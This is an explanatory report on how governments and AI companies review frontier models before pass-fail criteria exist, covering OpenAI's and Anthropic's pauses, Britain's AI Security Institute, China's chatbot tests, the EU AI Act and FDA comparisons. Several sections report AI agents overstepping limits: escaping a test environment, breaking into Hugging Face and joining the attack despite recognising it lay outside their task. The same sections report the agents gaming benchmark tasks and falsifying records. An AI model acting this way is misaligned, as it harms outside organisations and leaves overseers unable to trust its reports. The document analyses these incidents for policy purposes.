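OpenAI's behaviour in August 2026 is the best evidence that a capability threshold can slow a company down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company was concerned because its own models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July and because there were early signs that Astra might be Critical. The company paused some of Astra's training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI also began preparing a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

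The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had therefore postponed the hardest criteria, as Anthropic had with ASL-4, and had to work them out while a valuable model was on hold. A company in that position has a strong reason to decide that the safeguards it can build quickly are adequate. But OpenAI's staff knew far more about Astra than they could have known in 2025 about a hypothetical Critical model.

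A second pause followed on September 20, when a model in training found a flaw in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company then halted training and testing of its most capable models until October 1.

On November 18, OpenAI described new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a detailed summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI now reviews both the model and its safeguards before staff use the model for ordinary work, and again before customers get it. The first review matters because a model in staff use can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. If the evidence falls short of the required standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold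 the release. The summary gives 35 seconds as the time OpenAI needs to stop a research model's output, but it gives no figure for how strong the evidence has to be.

OpenAI wants that evidence to take the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called such arguments an "aspirational north star" and said the company was still working on a framework for them. OpenAI has also said it will push for international methods of deciding when AI development should slow or stop, which suggests it does not consider its own thresholds sufficient.

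### Does Anthropic's pause have an end condition?

On November 30 Amodei announced several restrictions on Anthropic's own work. He calls them experiments, not permanent commitments (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*).

| Restriction | When it ends |
|---|---|
| No use of a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable | 14 days after its training |
| No pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) of the next model | January 2027 at the earliest; Anthropic may extend the delay |
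| No general release of new frontier models | When Anthropic's misuse classifiers improve |

The pause on general release has a stated condition for ending, but Parekh's account gives no test, score or date that would show when Anthropic had met it. Raising the share of dangerous requests a classifier blocks from 95% to 96% would count as an improvement. Anthropic may have a stricter target internally, and it could announce a blocking rate without revealing its test questions, as it did for the Amazon bypass. Without a public target, an outsider could not tell whether the pause ended because the classifiers were ready or because a competitor had released a better model.

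The other two restrictions are easier to check but have no direct connection to safety, since 14 days will pass whether or not anyone learns anything about the model. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. Applying the 14-day wait to every new Anthropic model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Both estimates come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the inadequacy of the 14-day offer nearly left him speechless.

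Amodei wants a law that makes outside testing compulsory and lets the government block a release or training run that poses an unacceptable risk, instead of leaving companies to set the limits themselves. The law would also block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Decisions would follow a well-defined process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to letting the industry police itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

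Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block models but doubts that it could avoid disputed judgments, because the science of risk assessment is too weak. He would rather limit the computing power companies spend on AI research. Officials could measure computing power far more easily than whether safeguards had kept up with a model's abilities. But a limit would hold back harmless research along with dangerous research, and someone would still have to decide when it was safe to raise it.

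## How have Britain, China and the European Union handled missing criteria?

Britain, China and the European Union all began overseeing advanced AI before they could define what makes a model acceptable. Britain tests models without passing or failing them. China approved its first chatbots six months before it published a finished test. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI and lets developers of the most capable models write their own acceptance criteria.

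### Britain's tests without a verdict

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests models that developers agree to share. Its staff look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and try to get around safeguards. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* also describes plans to study how much a model adds to what criminals could do without it. The institute reports its findings to the developer and the government, but it cannot stop a release.

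UK AISI gives no verdict because it considers the science "too nascent" for outside evaluators to certify that a system is safe. It describes an evaluation as a snapshot of what a model can do. Its testers also work under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. These conditions help testers find out what a model is capable of, but they can exaggerate what an ordinary customer could get from it. They also carry risks. In one routine hacking test, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

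Different institutes use different tests. OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to the British institute but objected that its methods did not match those of CAISI, its American counterpart, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. Without common methods, a developer can't tell whether a worse result from the British institute reflects a worse model or a harder test.

In the best-documented case of British findings changing a product, the institute's testers attacked prototypes of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, from May to August 2025. After each round, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led engineers to change the products. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that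 outside experts recruited by OpenAI made 110 attack attempts on ChatGPT Agent, 16 of which exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI fixed problems before the launch.

So testing can improve a model even when nobody has defined what counts as passing. But the only thresholds in this account are OpenAI's, and OpenAI decided which findings needed a fix. The institute could not have required one. Its lack of power may even have helped, since a company has less reason to hide an early prototype from testers who can't block it.

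UK AISI hopes its results will give governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene", though it can't publish all of them because some are sensitive. The results it does publish can be hard to act on. In September 2026 it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked other organisations' software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. The comparison is worrying, but a minister would still have to decide what rate would justify intervening.

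### How China approved chatbots before it had a test

China's rules for public generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023. They required a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion, a category that in practice covers nearly every public chatbot. Baidu's ERNIE Bot and several competitors had permission to launch by August 31, according to TechNode's *11 Chinese tech companies granted permission to fully release ChatGPT-like tools* (2023). The first draft of a detailed test, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, is dated October 11, about six weeks later.

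TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, finished writing the test in February 2024. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 risks, including inciting the overthrow of the socialist system, age discrimination and disclosing trade secrets. It tells companies to build three question banks and test their models on random samples from each.

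| Questions | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test limits false refusals. Its questions cover topics such as China's political system, history and culture, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses to discuss China. Companies must also check their training data. If they examine 4,000 items by hand, at least 96% must be acceptable.

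These are real pass-fail criteria, but the 90% mark is an average over very different risks. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 on each of the five types of commercial violation, or 100 in total. A model could answer all 100 unacceptably and still score about 95%. Companies also write the questions themselves, so those that write easy ones will reach 90% more easily.

A 95% refusal rate offers little protection against someone who keeps trying, since five independent attempts would give a 23% chance of at least one success. TC260's 2024 document reduced this problem by telling companies to take measures such as suspending users who entered prohibited content three times in a row or five times in a day.

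The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025, keeps the earlier pass marks for answers and refusals. But only the 90% mark is in the main text, while the refusal rates are in an appendix "for reference". The standard also replaces the limits of three and five attempts with a number that each company sets and announces.

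### What Chinese regulators require in practice

Meeting the published marks is not enough to get a chatbot approved. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, also tests models directly, including on questions about President Xi Jinping, as Euronews (2024) reported. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* is the most detailed account of these tests. Its pseudonymous writer, Bit Wise, interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 for the newsletter ChinaTalk. According to Bit Wise, a company gives officials test accounts before launch and may have to retrain its model several times until they are satisfied. The government does not publish what these officials test. The lawyers sometimes contradicted one another, and the procedure kept changing, so one company's experience may not predict another's.

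Provincial officials in China often demand higher scores than the published ones. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, in Bit Wise, reports that the Chinese technology company NetEase recommends a refusal rate of at least 97% and a bank of 5,000 to 10,000 questions. NetEase sells help with compliance, so it has a reason to make the process sound demanding. But the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, reported even larger banks of 20,000 to 70,000 questions. Chinese officials seem to have become stricter than the written test, unlike NASA's reviewers, who came to accept more O-ring damage than their written requirements allowed.

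One of the lawyers told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it adjusts the model and tries again, perhaps for a long time. By August 2024 the regulator had announced 190 successful filings. It does not publish unsuccessful ones, so outsiders can't count the companies that are still waiting or gave up. The same was true of American encryption exports in the 1990s. The Chinese news site 36Kr had estimated in May that about 45% of the country's 305 models had registered. The rest may not all have been stuck in review, because academic institutions built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to release them.

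The published test mostly leaves out the severe risks that worry American and British officials. TC260's 2024 document told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons, but included no tests for these risks. Bit Wise found that the draft national standard dropped even this warning. None of the 31 risks in the final standard specifically concerns malware, weapons or loss of control, although an answer explaining how to make a weapon might count as content that the law prohibits. The question banks also don't require testers to try to trick a model into answering, which is how the Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. Chinese officials may test for some of these risks privately, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected political and other prohibited content to be the main concern.

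### The EU's delay for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Providers must manage risks, keep records and make the systems accurate enough for their purpose. European standards bodies were supposed to turn these general duties into technical standards, and a company that met the standards would be presumed to comply with the law.

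The standards were not ready in time. In 2026 the EU postponed most of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2, 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The delay gives companies a better chance of knowing what they must do before they face penalties. It also spares them from building one set of precautions now and another when the standards arrive.

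But the systems remain on sale in the meantime. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in 2027 could escape requirements that would apply if it went on sale a year later. American law made a similar concession to medical devices sold before 1976, and decades later some of them were still the basis for clearing new devices. The EU exemption is narrower, because a new hiring tool can't avoid the duties by resembling an old one.

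### Criteria that developers write for themselves

In August 2025, the EU's AI Act began imposing duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, before standards for those models were in place. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs to this group, but it sets no numerical threshold for judging whether a model's risks are acceptable.

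A code of practice that independent experts drafted for the EU in 2025 lets developers set their own thresholds for acceptable risk. Each signatory must define measurable levels of risk, justify which levels it accepts, leave a safety margin, and proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The levels will usually depend on the model's abilities. The code covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, so it fits the severe risks much better than China's test. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

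This resembles the capability thresholds that companies had already published, but a developer must now defend its choices to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models. The office could not compel anyone during the first year.

The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require safeguards, impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and restrict or recall a model. These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The office's evaluation unit then had 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The European Commission says on its AI Act Service Desk website that it prefers to begin with private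 "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these are not enough.

Within weeks, the AI Office used one of those powers. On August 24 it sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of the most capable models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative until then. On September 11 a Commission spokesman told reporters that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

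The office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their models broke into outside organisations during the summer. Both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests to developers cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question is whether models run in test environments they can't escape.

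Whether the Act covers the escapes may decide the investigation before anyone considers what risk is acceptable. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, and some lawyers think this puts the escapes outside the office's authority. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the same doubt. If the lawyers are right, the EU could examine a model's dangers once customers have it, but not an accident that happened while its developer was testing it.

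Developers can't learn from any of these steps how much risk the office will accept. The office can demand safeguards if its evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern, but the Act sets no numerical threshold for that either. The office's first decision to overrule a company's own criteria could therefore become an important precedent, provided it publishes its reasons. If it settles every case privately, companies will learn only from their own cases, as American encryption exporters did from their talks with the NSA.

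### How one model would fare

Consider again the model that completes 6 of 10 hacking tasks and has safeguards that block 97% of dangerous requests.

| Where | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Britain | The institute would report the hacking score and any way it found around the safeguards. The developer would decide what to fix and when to release. |
| China | The hacking score would not count toward the published marks. Officials would test the model's answers and could hold back a public chatbot until they were satisfied. |
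| EU, general-purpose rules | The developer would compare both results with its own criteria and report to the AI Office, which could demand changes. |
| EU, high-risk rules | A company using the model to screen job applicants would have no high-risk duties until December 2027. |

China moved fastest, going from a new law to a working barrier in 16 days, and it now has the clearest numerical criteria. This was easier because its test mostly measures whether an answer contains prohibited content, which a person can judge by reading it. Judging whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon is much harder. China could still easily extend its existing procedure to some severe risks by adding 500 questions about malware and dangerous pathogens, with the same 95% refusal mark. That test would be crude, and 95% would probably be too low, but the omission seems to reflect Chinese officials'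 priorities more than the limits of what they can measure.

Companies could influence all of these arrangements. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei's cloud company helped draft China's national standard. Alibaba had publicly asked for looser controls on training data, but the final standard kept the 2024 limits on prohibited content, although it moved some of them to the reference appendix. Regulators also demand higher scores than the standard the companies helped write, so they do not appear to be captured, at least on political content.

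The British institute depends on developers for access, which gives it a reason to avoid offending them, but its September finding about GPT-6 Astra was unflattering to OpenAI. Developers have the most direct influence under the EU's rules, because they write the acceptance criteria themselves. The AI Office's rejection of OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents suggests that it won't accept everything they send. Telling a company that its limit on risk is too high would be stronger evidence of this.

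## Does starting without criteria make AI safer?

Reviewing AI models before pass-fail criteria exist makes AI safer if reviewers catch dangers that would otherwise reach the public. It could also make AI less safe, for instance if companies stop looking for flaws because a discovery might get their model banned. Nobody has measured the overall effect. The best figures on reviewing new products without guidelines come from medical devices, and they measure delay rather than safety.

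### The case for starting early

Companies keep releasing products while officials write criteria, which can take years. The FDA took more than seven to produce a lasting definition of "substantial evidence" for drugs. Suppose writing criteria for AI takes one year, ten frontier models come out in that time, and each has a 2% chance of being seriously dangerous. If reviewers relying on judgment alone would stop half of the dangerous ones, waiting for criteria creates about a one-in-ten chance of releasing a dangerous model that they would have stopped. If they would stop none, waiting adds no risk. Frances Kelsey stopped thalidomide under a vague standard, but Canadian officials approved it, so judgment can work but isn't reliable.

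People who write criteria before seeing any cases may also measure the wrong thing. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when the models broke into Hugging Face. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the models found a way to produce correct answers without completing the tasks, and that OpenAI's scoring would probably have accepted them. A government that had already adopted a score on this test as its threshold could have mistaken cheating for success. People discovered the problem by running the test on very persistent models and reading what they did.

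Secret or unwritten criteria are also harder to game. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, told Axios (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*) that AI companies could "game" benchmarks to get around regulation, much as Nvidia designed chips to stay just within the export limits. But a company can game an unwritten standard by persuading the reviewer, and outsiders are less likely to notice.

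The strongest argument for starting early is that reviewers learn from reviewing, but this depends on whether they keep and use what they learn. Officials may have learned a lot from GPT-5.6, but because they stopped asking for limits on it without publishing a reason, other developers learned almost nothing.

### When a written rule pays for itself

The choice depends partly on how much work a rule saves. By Kaplow's reasoning, a rule has to save at least as much work in later cases as it takes to write. Suppose a rule takes 100 units of work to write and saves officials 5 units in each case they decide. After 20 cases, it has saved as much work as it took to write.

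New AI models may make the rule obsolete before officials get 20 cases. The table shows a rule's lifetime savings minus the 100 units it cost to write.

| Cases a year | Rule lasts six months | Rule lasts one year | Rule lasts three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −75 | −50 | +50 |
| 50 | +25 | +150 | +650 |

With ten cases a year, a rule is worth writing only if it lasts more than two years. A rule based on a particular hacking test probably won't, so on these numbers officials should decide case by case.

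However, ten models a year may involve far more than ten uses of the rule, because developers' customers need it too. Without the rule, a bank that wants to build its fraud detection on a new model has to guess whether officials will withdraw the model. If 200 such customers each spend half a unit guessing, the total is 100 units, which is enough on its own to justify the rule.

Officials also don't have to start again every time a rule expires. If updating last year's version takes 20 units of work instead of 100, the update saves that much work after four cases. Early reviews can also make the first version easier to write. Deciding five cases without a rule takes an extra 25 units. If the experience cuts the work of writing the rule from 100 units to 40, the total is 65, so starting early took less effort. If it cuts the work only to 80, the total is 105, and officials should have written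 the rule first.

These costs exclude the harm from wrong decisions, which could be much larger. Reviewers who follow a bad rule repeat the same mistake until someone changes the rule, while reviewers without a rule can correct a mistake in the next case but can also make a new one.

### How much longer the first applicants wait

In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, Ariel Dora Stern (2017) examined 30 years of FDA records on high-risk medical devices such as coronary stents and silicone breast implants. She found that the first device of a new type spent 34% longer in review than the devices that followed it. The difference was 7.2 months, which implies roughly 28 months of review for the first device and 21 for later ones. Stern estimated that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

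Stern found that approval times had little to do with how technically novel a device was. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* attributes the delay in approval more to procedure. FDA staff were unsure how to judge different kinds of studies, and manufacturers were unsure what data to submit. After the FDA published formal guidance for nine types of device, later applicants got through review about 40%, or 6.1 months, faster.

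The guidance may not be the only reason reviews became faster. The FDA probably published it when its staff already understood a type of device fairly well, so reviews might have become faster anyway. Stern's results also fit the argument that reviewers learn by reviewing, since the FDA could base its guidance on the early applications. The companies that applied first went through slower reviews while the FDA learned, and their competitors got much of the benefit.

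Small companies were less willing to go first. Financially constrained firms were between 25% and 52% less common among first entrants than among followers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says small AI developers have a further disadvantage because the White House mostly left them out when it previewed its framework.

A longer wait isn't necessarily bad for safety. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared medical devices in the United States and the EU and concluded that the stricter American testing produced valuable information. In their model, American policy was close to optimal for companies and patients combined, while the EU would have gained from more testing. The best argument for published guidance is therefore that it removes the part of the delay in which nobody learns anything about the product.

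AI reviews have been much shorter. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 spent about two weeks in limited release. Google reported giving the government a later model before release, with no public dispute. Stern's work would predict this pattern, but three models are far too few to test that prediction.

### Did review come too late for the Hugging Face intrusion?

Review before release can't prevent harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and reached the internet, according to the company's technical report. Between July 11 and 13, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The models were trying to do well on the test, and nobody had told them to attack anyone. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 AI agents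 (copies of the models working on separate tasks) that communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

OpenAI could have acted sooner.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was exchanging messages with others and had forbidden internet access | The leaders responsible for incidents still did not understand the importance of the messages in early July |
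| June 27 | A security alert led staff to unusual activity by agents taking the hacking test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| July 5 | Agents had gained administrator control of an internal system | Staff took the system offline, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | Another alert revealed agents inside OpenAI's own infrastructure | Staff stopped the test and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

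Agents reached the internet again on July 8, one day after the tests resumed. By the time OpenAI stopped them, the intrusion at Hugging Face was over and Hugging Face had already announced it. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded faster to some of the early signs.

The US review would probably not have helped. The June order gives the government access to a model shortly before its release, but OpenAI never intended to release the research prototype that did most of the damage. Officials had also not finished the framework, though even a perfect acceptance threshold for releases would not have applied to this prototype.

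A written rule for stopping tests might have helped much more. If OpenAI had required staff to halt every related run whenever an agent gained forbidden internet access, they would have had to stop in late May. Such a rule would also interrupt some harmless experiments, and it would work only if staff noticed and reported the access. But OpenAI could write it without first settling how much risk society should accept from AI. Without such a rule, staff had evidence of trouble by June 27 and still had to decide for themselves whether it was serious enough to stop the tests.

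Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models, like OpenAI's, hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to solve this. Testing models earlier and more aggressively could therefore increase the risk of an accident, especially when testers switch off safeguards to see everything a model can do.

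Review before release is still useful. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses on its commercial products would have identified the July activity as unsafe, but it had not applied that monitoring to the test. Release also gives many people access to a model, including some who want to do harm. The intrusion is a reason to check models during development as well, but one company's accident isn't enough to show how much of the total risk arises at that stage.

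### Reporting flaws when a report can trigger a ban

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after officials learned of Amazon's report on a flaw. People who find the next flaw may worry that reporting it will lead to another restriction. A company may also search less thoroughly for flaws. If a search turns up ten flaws and each has an independent 1% chance of leading to a ban, the search creates almost a 10% chance of losing the model. Not looking therefore seems safer for the company, but a criminal may later find the same flaws.

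Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the Amazon report, did not think the flaw justified the restrictions. She signed an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift them and re-examine the analysis behind them. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether "objective national security concerns" had driven the decision, pointing to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, according to CyberScoop. He didn't prove another motive, but researchers who suspect that officials will use a report for political purposes have one more reason to withhold it. Without published criteria, officials can't easily show that the suspicion is wrong.

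Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their findings might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. They were worried about companies' willingness to cooperate in general, not specifically about a government ban.

Companies showed little sign of a broad retreat after June. Anthropic opened a programme for outside researchers to report ways around Fable 5's safeguards. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion one day after discovering it, and Anthropic and Meta then described their own incidents. OpenAI's disclosure is weaker evidence than the other two, because Hugging Face was already investigating and had found traces that led back to OpenAI.

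People could plausibly stop reporting flaws, but this is still conjecture. Nobody has published a count of flaw reports before and after June 12, and a count would be hard to interpret because Anthropic's new programme should have increased the number.

Companies can also limit an investigation after they disclose an incident. OpenAI let the outside team, led by METR, work at its offices for six days, four more than planned, and gave them over a thousand unredacted records of what agents had done. But OpenAI defined the scope, which excluded its own investigation process, and could remove non-public information from the published report. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) called these limits "terrifying". According to The Decoder, METR has asked for independent investigations of root causes, with access to staff, training data and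 the models.

### Blocking useful requests

A developer that doesn't know how safe is safe enough may build stricter filters than necessary. Because dangerous requests are rare, blocking slightly more of them can mean blocking many more harmless ones. Suppose a model gets a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. One filter blocks 95 of the dangerous requests and 1% of the harmless ones, while a stricter filter blocks 99 and 3%. The stricter filter blocks four more dangerous requests but about 20,000 more harmless ones, or 5,000 for each additional dangerous request. This could still be worthwhile if one of the four would have led to a hospital being shut down.

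Fable 5 provides evidence of the effect, but no figures. According to Anthropic, repairing the Amazon bypass caused more false alarms, on top of a safety margin that was already much larger than in any earlier launch. The company chose that margin before the ban, so the government's unclear criteria can explain at most the later increase in false alarms.

Blocking harmless requests can make the public less safe when the requests come from people defending computer systems. Moussouris criticises "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from finding software flaws, leaving the flaws for attackers to find. She runs a company that helps clients manage such flaws, so she knows the work well but has a commercial interest in it. Anthropic reduces the harm by sending blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so many defenders get a weaker answer instead of none.

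A published criterion wouldn't necessarily reduce overblocking. If officials required filters to stop 99.9% of dangerous requests and set no limit on false alarms, developers would have an incentive to block more. China's test counts refusals of acceptable questions as errors, but neither US officials nor Anthropic published a similar limit for the Fable 5 repair.

### Dangers that a hacking test can miss

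The coverage threshold in the June order is based on hacking ability. A model poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens could fall below it. Nobody has shown that such a model has escaped review, and the largest developers have their own thresholds for biological weapons. The gap would matter most for a specialised biology model from a company with no safety policy.

A more immediate problem is that a test of ability can miss how a model behaves. Two models could have the same hacking score even if one stays within its assigned task and the other attacks strangers to complete it. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in anyway. The score from the test OpenAI was running would not have revealed this.

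The agents also falsified parts of about 7% of the records that the investigators checked for tampering. The changes were small, and the investigators could still reconstruct much of what had happened. But even small changes could hide a serious problem from a reviewer who reads only a model's final score and a summary of its actions.

In a narrow review, a few specialists can test hacking thoroughly, whereas a small office that tries to cover every danger might do all of it badly. Officials also had good reason to start with hacking, given what Mythos 5 could do. But an office might keep measuring hacking because it knows how, even after other dangers have become more important.

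### What a pass tells the public

The public can't tell how reassuring a pass is without knowing what the review would have stopped. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, and a good review refuses 80% of those and wrongly refuses 10% of the safe ones. About 2.4% of the models that pass are then dangerous. If the review never refuses anything, the figure is 10%. In both cases, the public would hear that a model had passed. Someone who assumed the review was good when it never refused anything would underestimate the chance that a passing model is dangerous by a factor of about four.

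Fable 5 shows that a pass may mean little. The government tested the model before its launch, but that testing did not guarantee the government's approval three days later. The government's later view does not necessarily mean the model was unsafe.

Officials had reportedly given GPT-5.6 a "green light". Within four days of its general release, agents running a version of the model were taking part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and one of them ran code on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI had switched off that version's filters and reduced its other safeguards for a test. The intrusion shows that the "green light" covered only one way of using the model, so anyone who took it to mean that GPT-5.6 was safe would have been badly misled. It doesn't show that officials were wrong to accept the release, because customers got a better-protected version.

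It is unknown whether many people understood it that way. The White House denied having approved anything, which may have led some businesses to trust the review less. Britain's institute tries to prevent the misunderstanding by refusing to certify models as safe. That is more honest than passing models without defined criteria, but it leaves customers to decide what the test results mean.

### Do unclear rules send customers to Chinese models?

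Critics of the June restrictions also argued that unpredictable reviews would drive customers to Chinese models. If American officials have no control over those models' safeguards, a strict review at home could leave people using AI with weaker safeguards. Stan (2026) reported in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that about 100 security leaders made a version of this argument. They said the ban disarmed defenders while GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, filled the gap.

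Some customers appear to have turned to Chinese models. Axios reported in June that use of open Chinese models had surged in recent weeks, and that several were near the top of the usage rankings on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. But Axios linked the surge to customers' efforts to cut costs, so it might have happened without any restrictions. Developers who use OpenRouter can also switch models easily, so their choices may not reflect those of a large bank or hospital.

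Hugging Face used a Chinese model on its own computers while responding to the July intrusion, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). A Western company under attack therefore found a Chinese model useful, but American review rules may not have been the reason. Fable 5 was back on sale by then, and a company might want to run a model itself to keep evidence of a break-in private.

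The argument also combines two different causes. A customer who loses Fable 5 overnight needs a replacement even if the government banned it under a clear rule. Unclear criteria add the fear of losing the next model too. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". His complaint is credible, but it is about planning in general, and he has money at stake.

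Restrictions could matter less for safety if Chinese models are already as capable as American ones. Axios cited two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If those results hold in real attacks, attackers could still use an equally good tool while customers went without Fable 5. Moussouris also argues that the restrictions did not slow Chinese developers down. This is an objection to the restrictions themselves, which clearer criteria would not address.

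A better test would compare businesses that relied on Fable 5 with similar ones that used other American models. If the first group switched to Chinese models more often and stayed with them after Fable 5 came back on July 1, the loss of access probably contributed. To isolate the effect of unclear criteria, researchers would also need to know whether businesses that had never used Fable 5 switched because they feared another ban.

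## What has to be settled before the first review?

American law lets an agency decide cases before it has written rules for them, but gives it less freedom to do this when it refuses licences or imposes penalties. Some criteria depend on technical knowledge that may not exist yet, such as what score on a hacking test is dangerous. But officials can decide who has the burden of proof, and what happens if they miss a deadline, before they see any model.

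### Deciding case by case

The managers of a holding company called Federal Water Service bought some of its preferred stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganise it. Under one plan, their purchases would have given them more than 10% of the new company's common stock. They had hidden nothing, and no rule forbade the purchases, but the SEC refused to let them profit. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), reasoning that the SEC did not have to approve a harmful transaction just because the agency had failed to foresee it.

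The Court wanted agencies to use general rules "as much as possible", but described three situations in which they may need to decide case by case. An agency may face a problem it could not have foreseen, have too little experience to turn a tentative judgment into a fixed rule, or face a problem that varies too much for any general rule. The first two situations fit the AI reviews of 2026 well.

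Agencies can also make policy case by case for decades. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Bell Aerospace Co.* (1974), the Supreme Court held that the labor board did not need a rule before deciding whether a company's buyers counted as managers. According to ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, the board relied on individual cases for more than half a century, although it had the power to write rules.

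An agency that decides this way must give reasons. The Court rejected the SEC's first order in 1943 because the order relied on earlier court decisions that did not support it. The SEC then reached the same result, this time citing its own experience with reorganisations, and won. Judges in such cases consider only the reasons the agency gave at the time. If that principle applied to Fable 5, the Commerce Department could not defend a letter about foreign espionage by pointing to a flaw in the model's safeguards.

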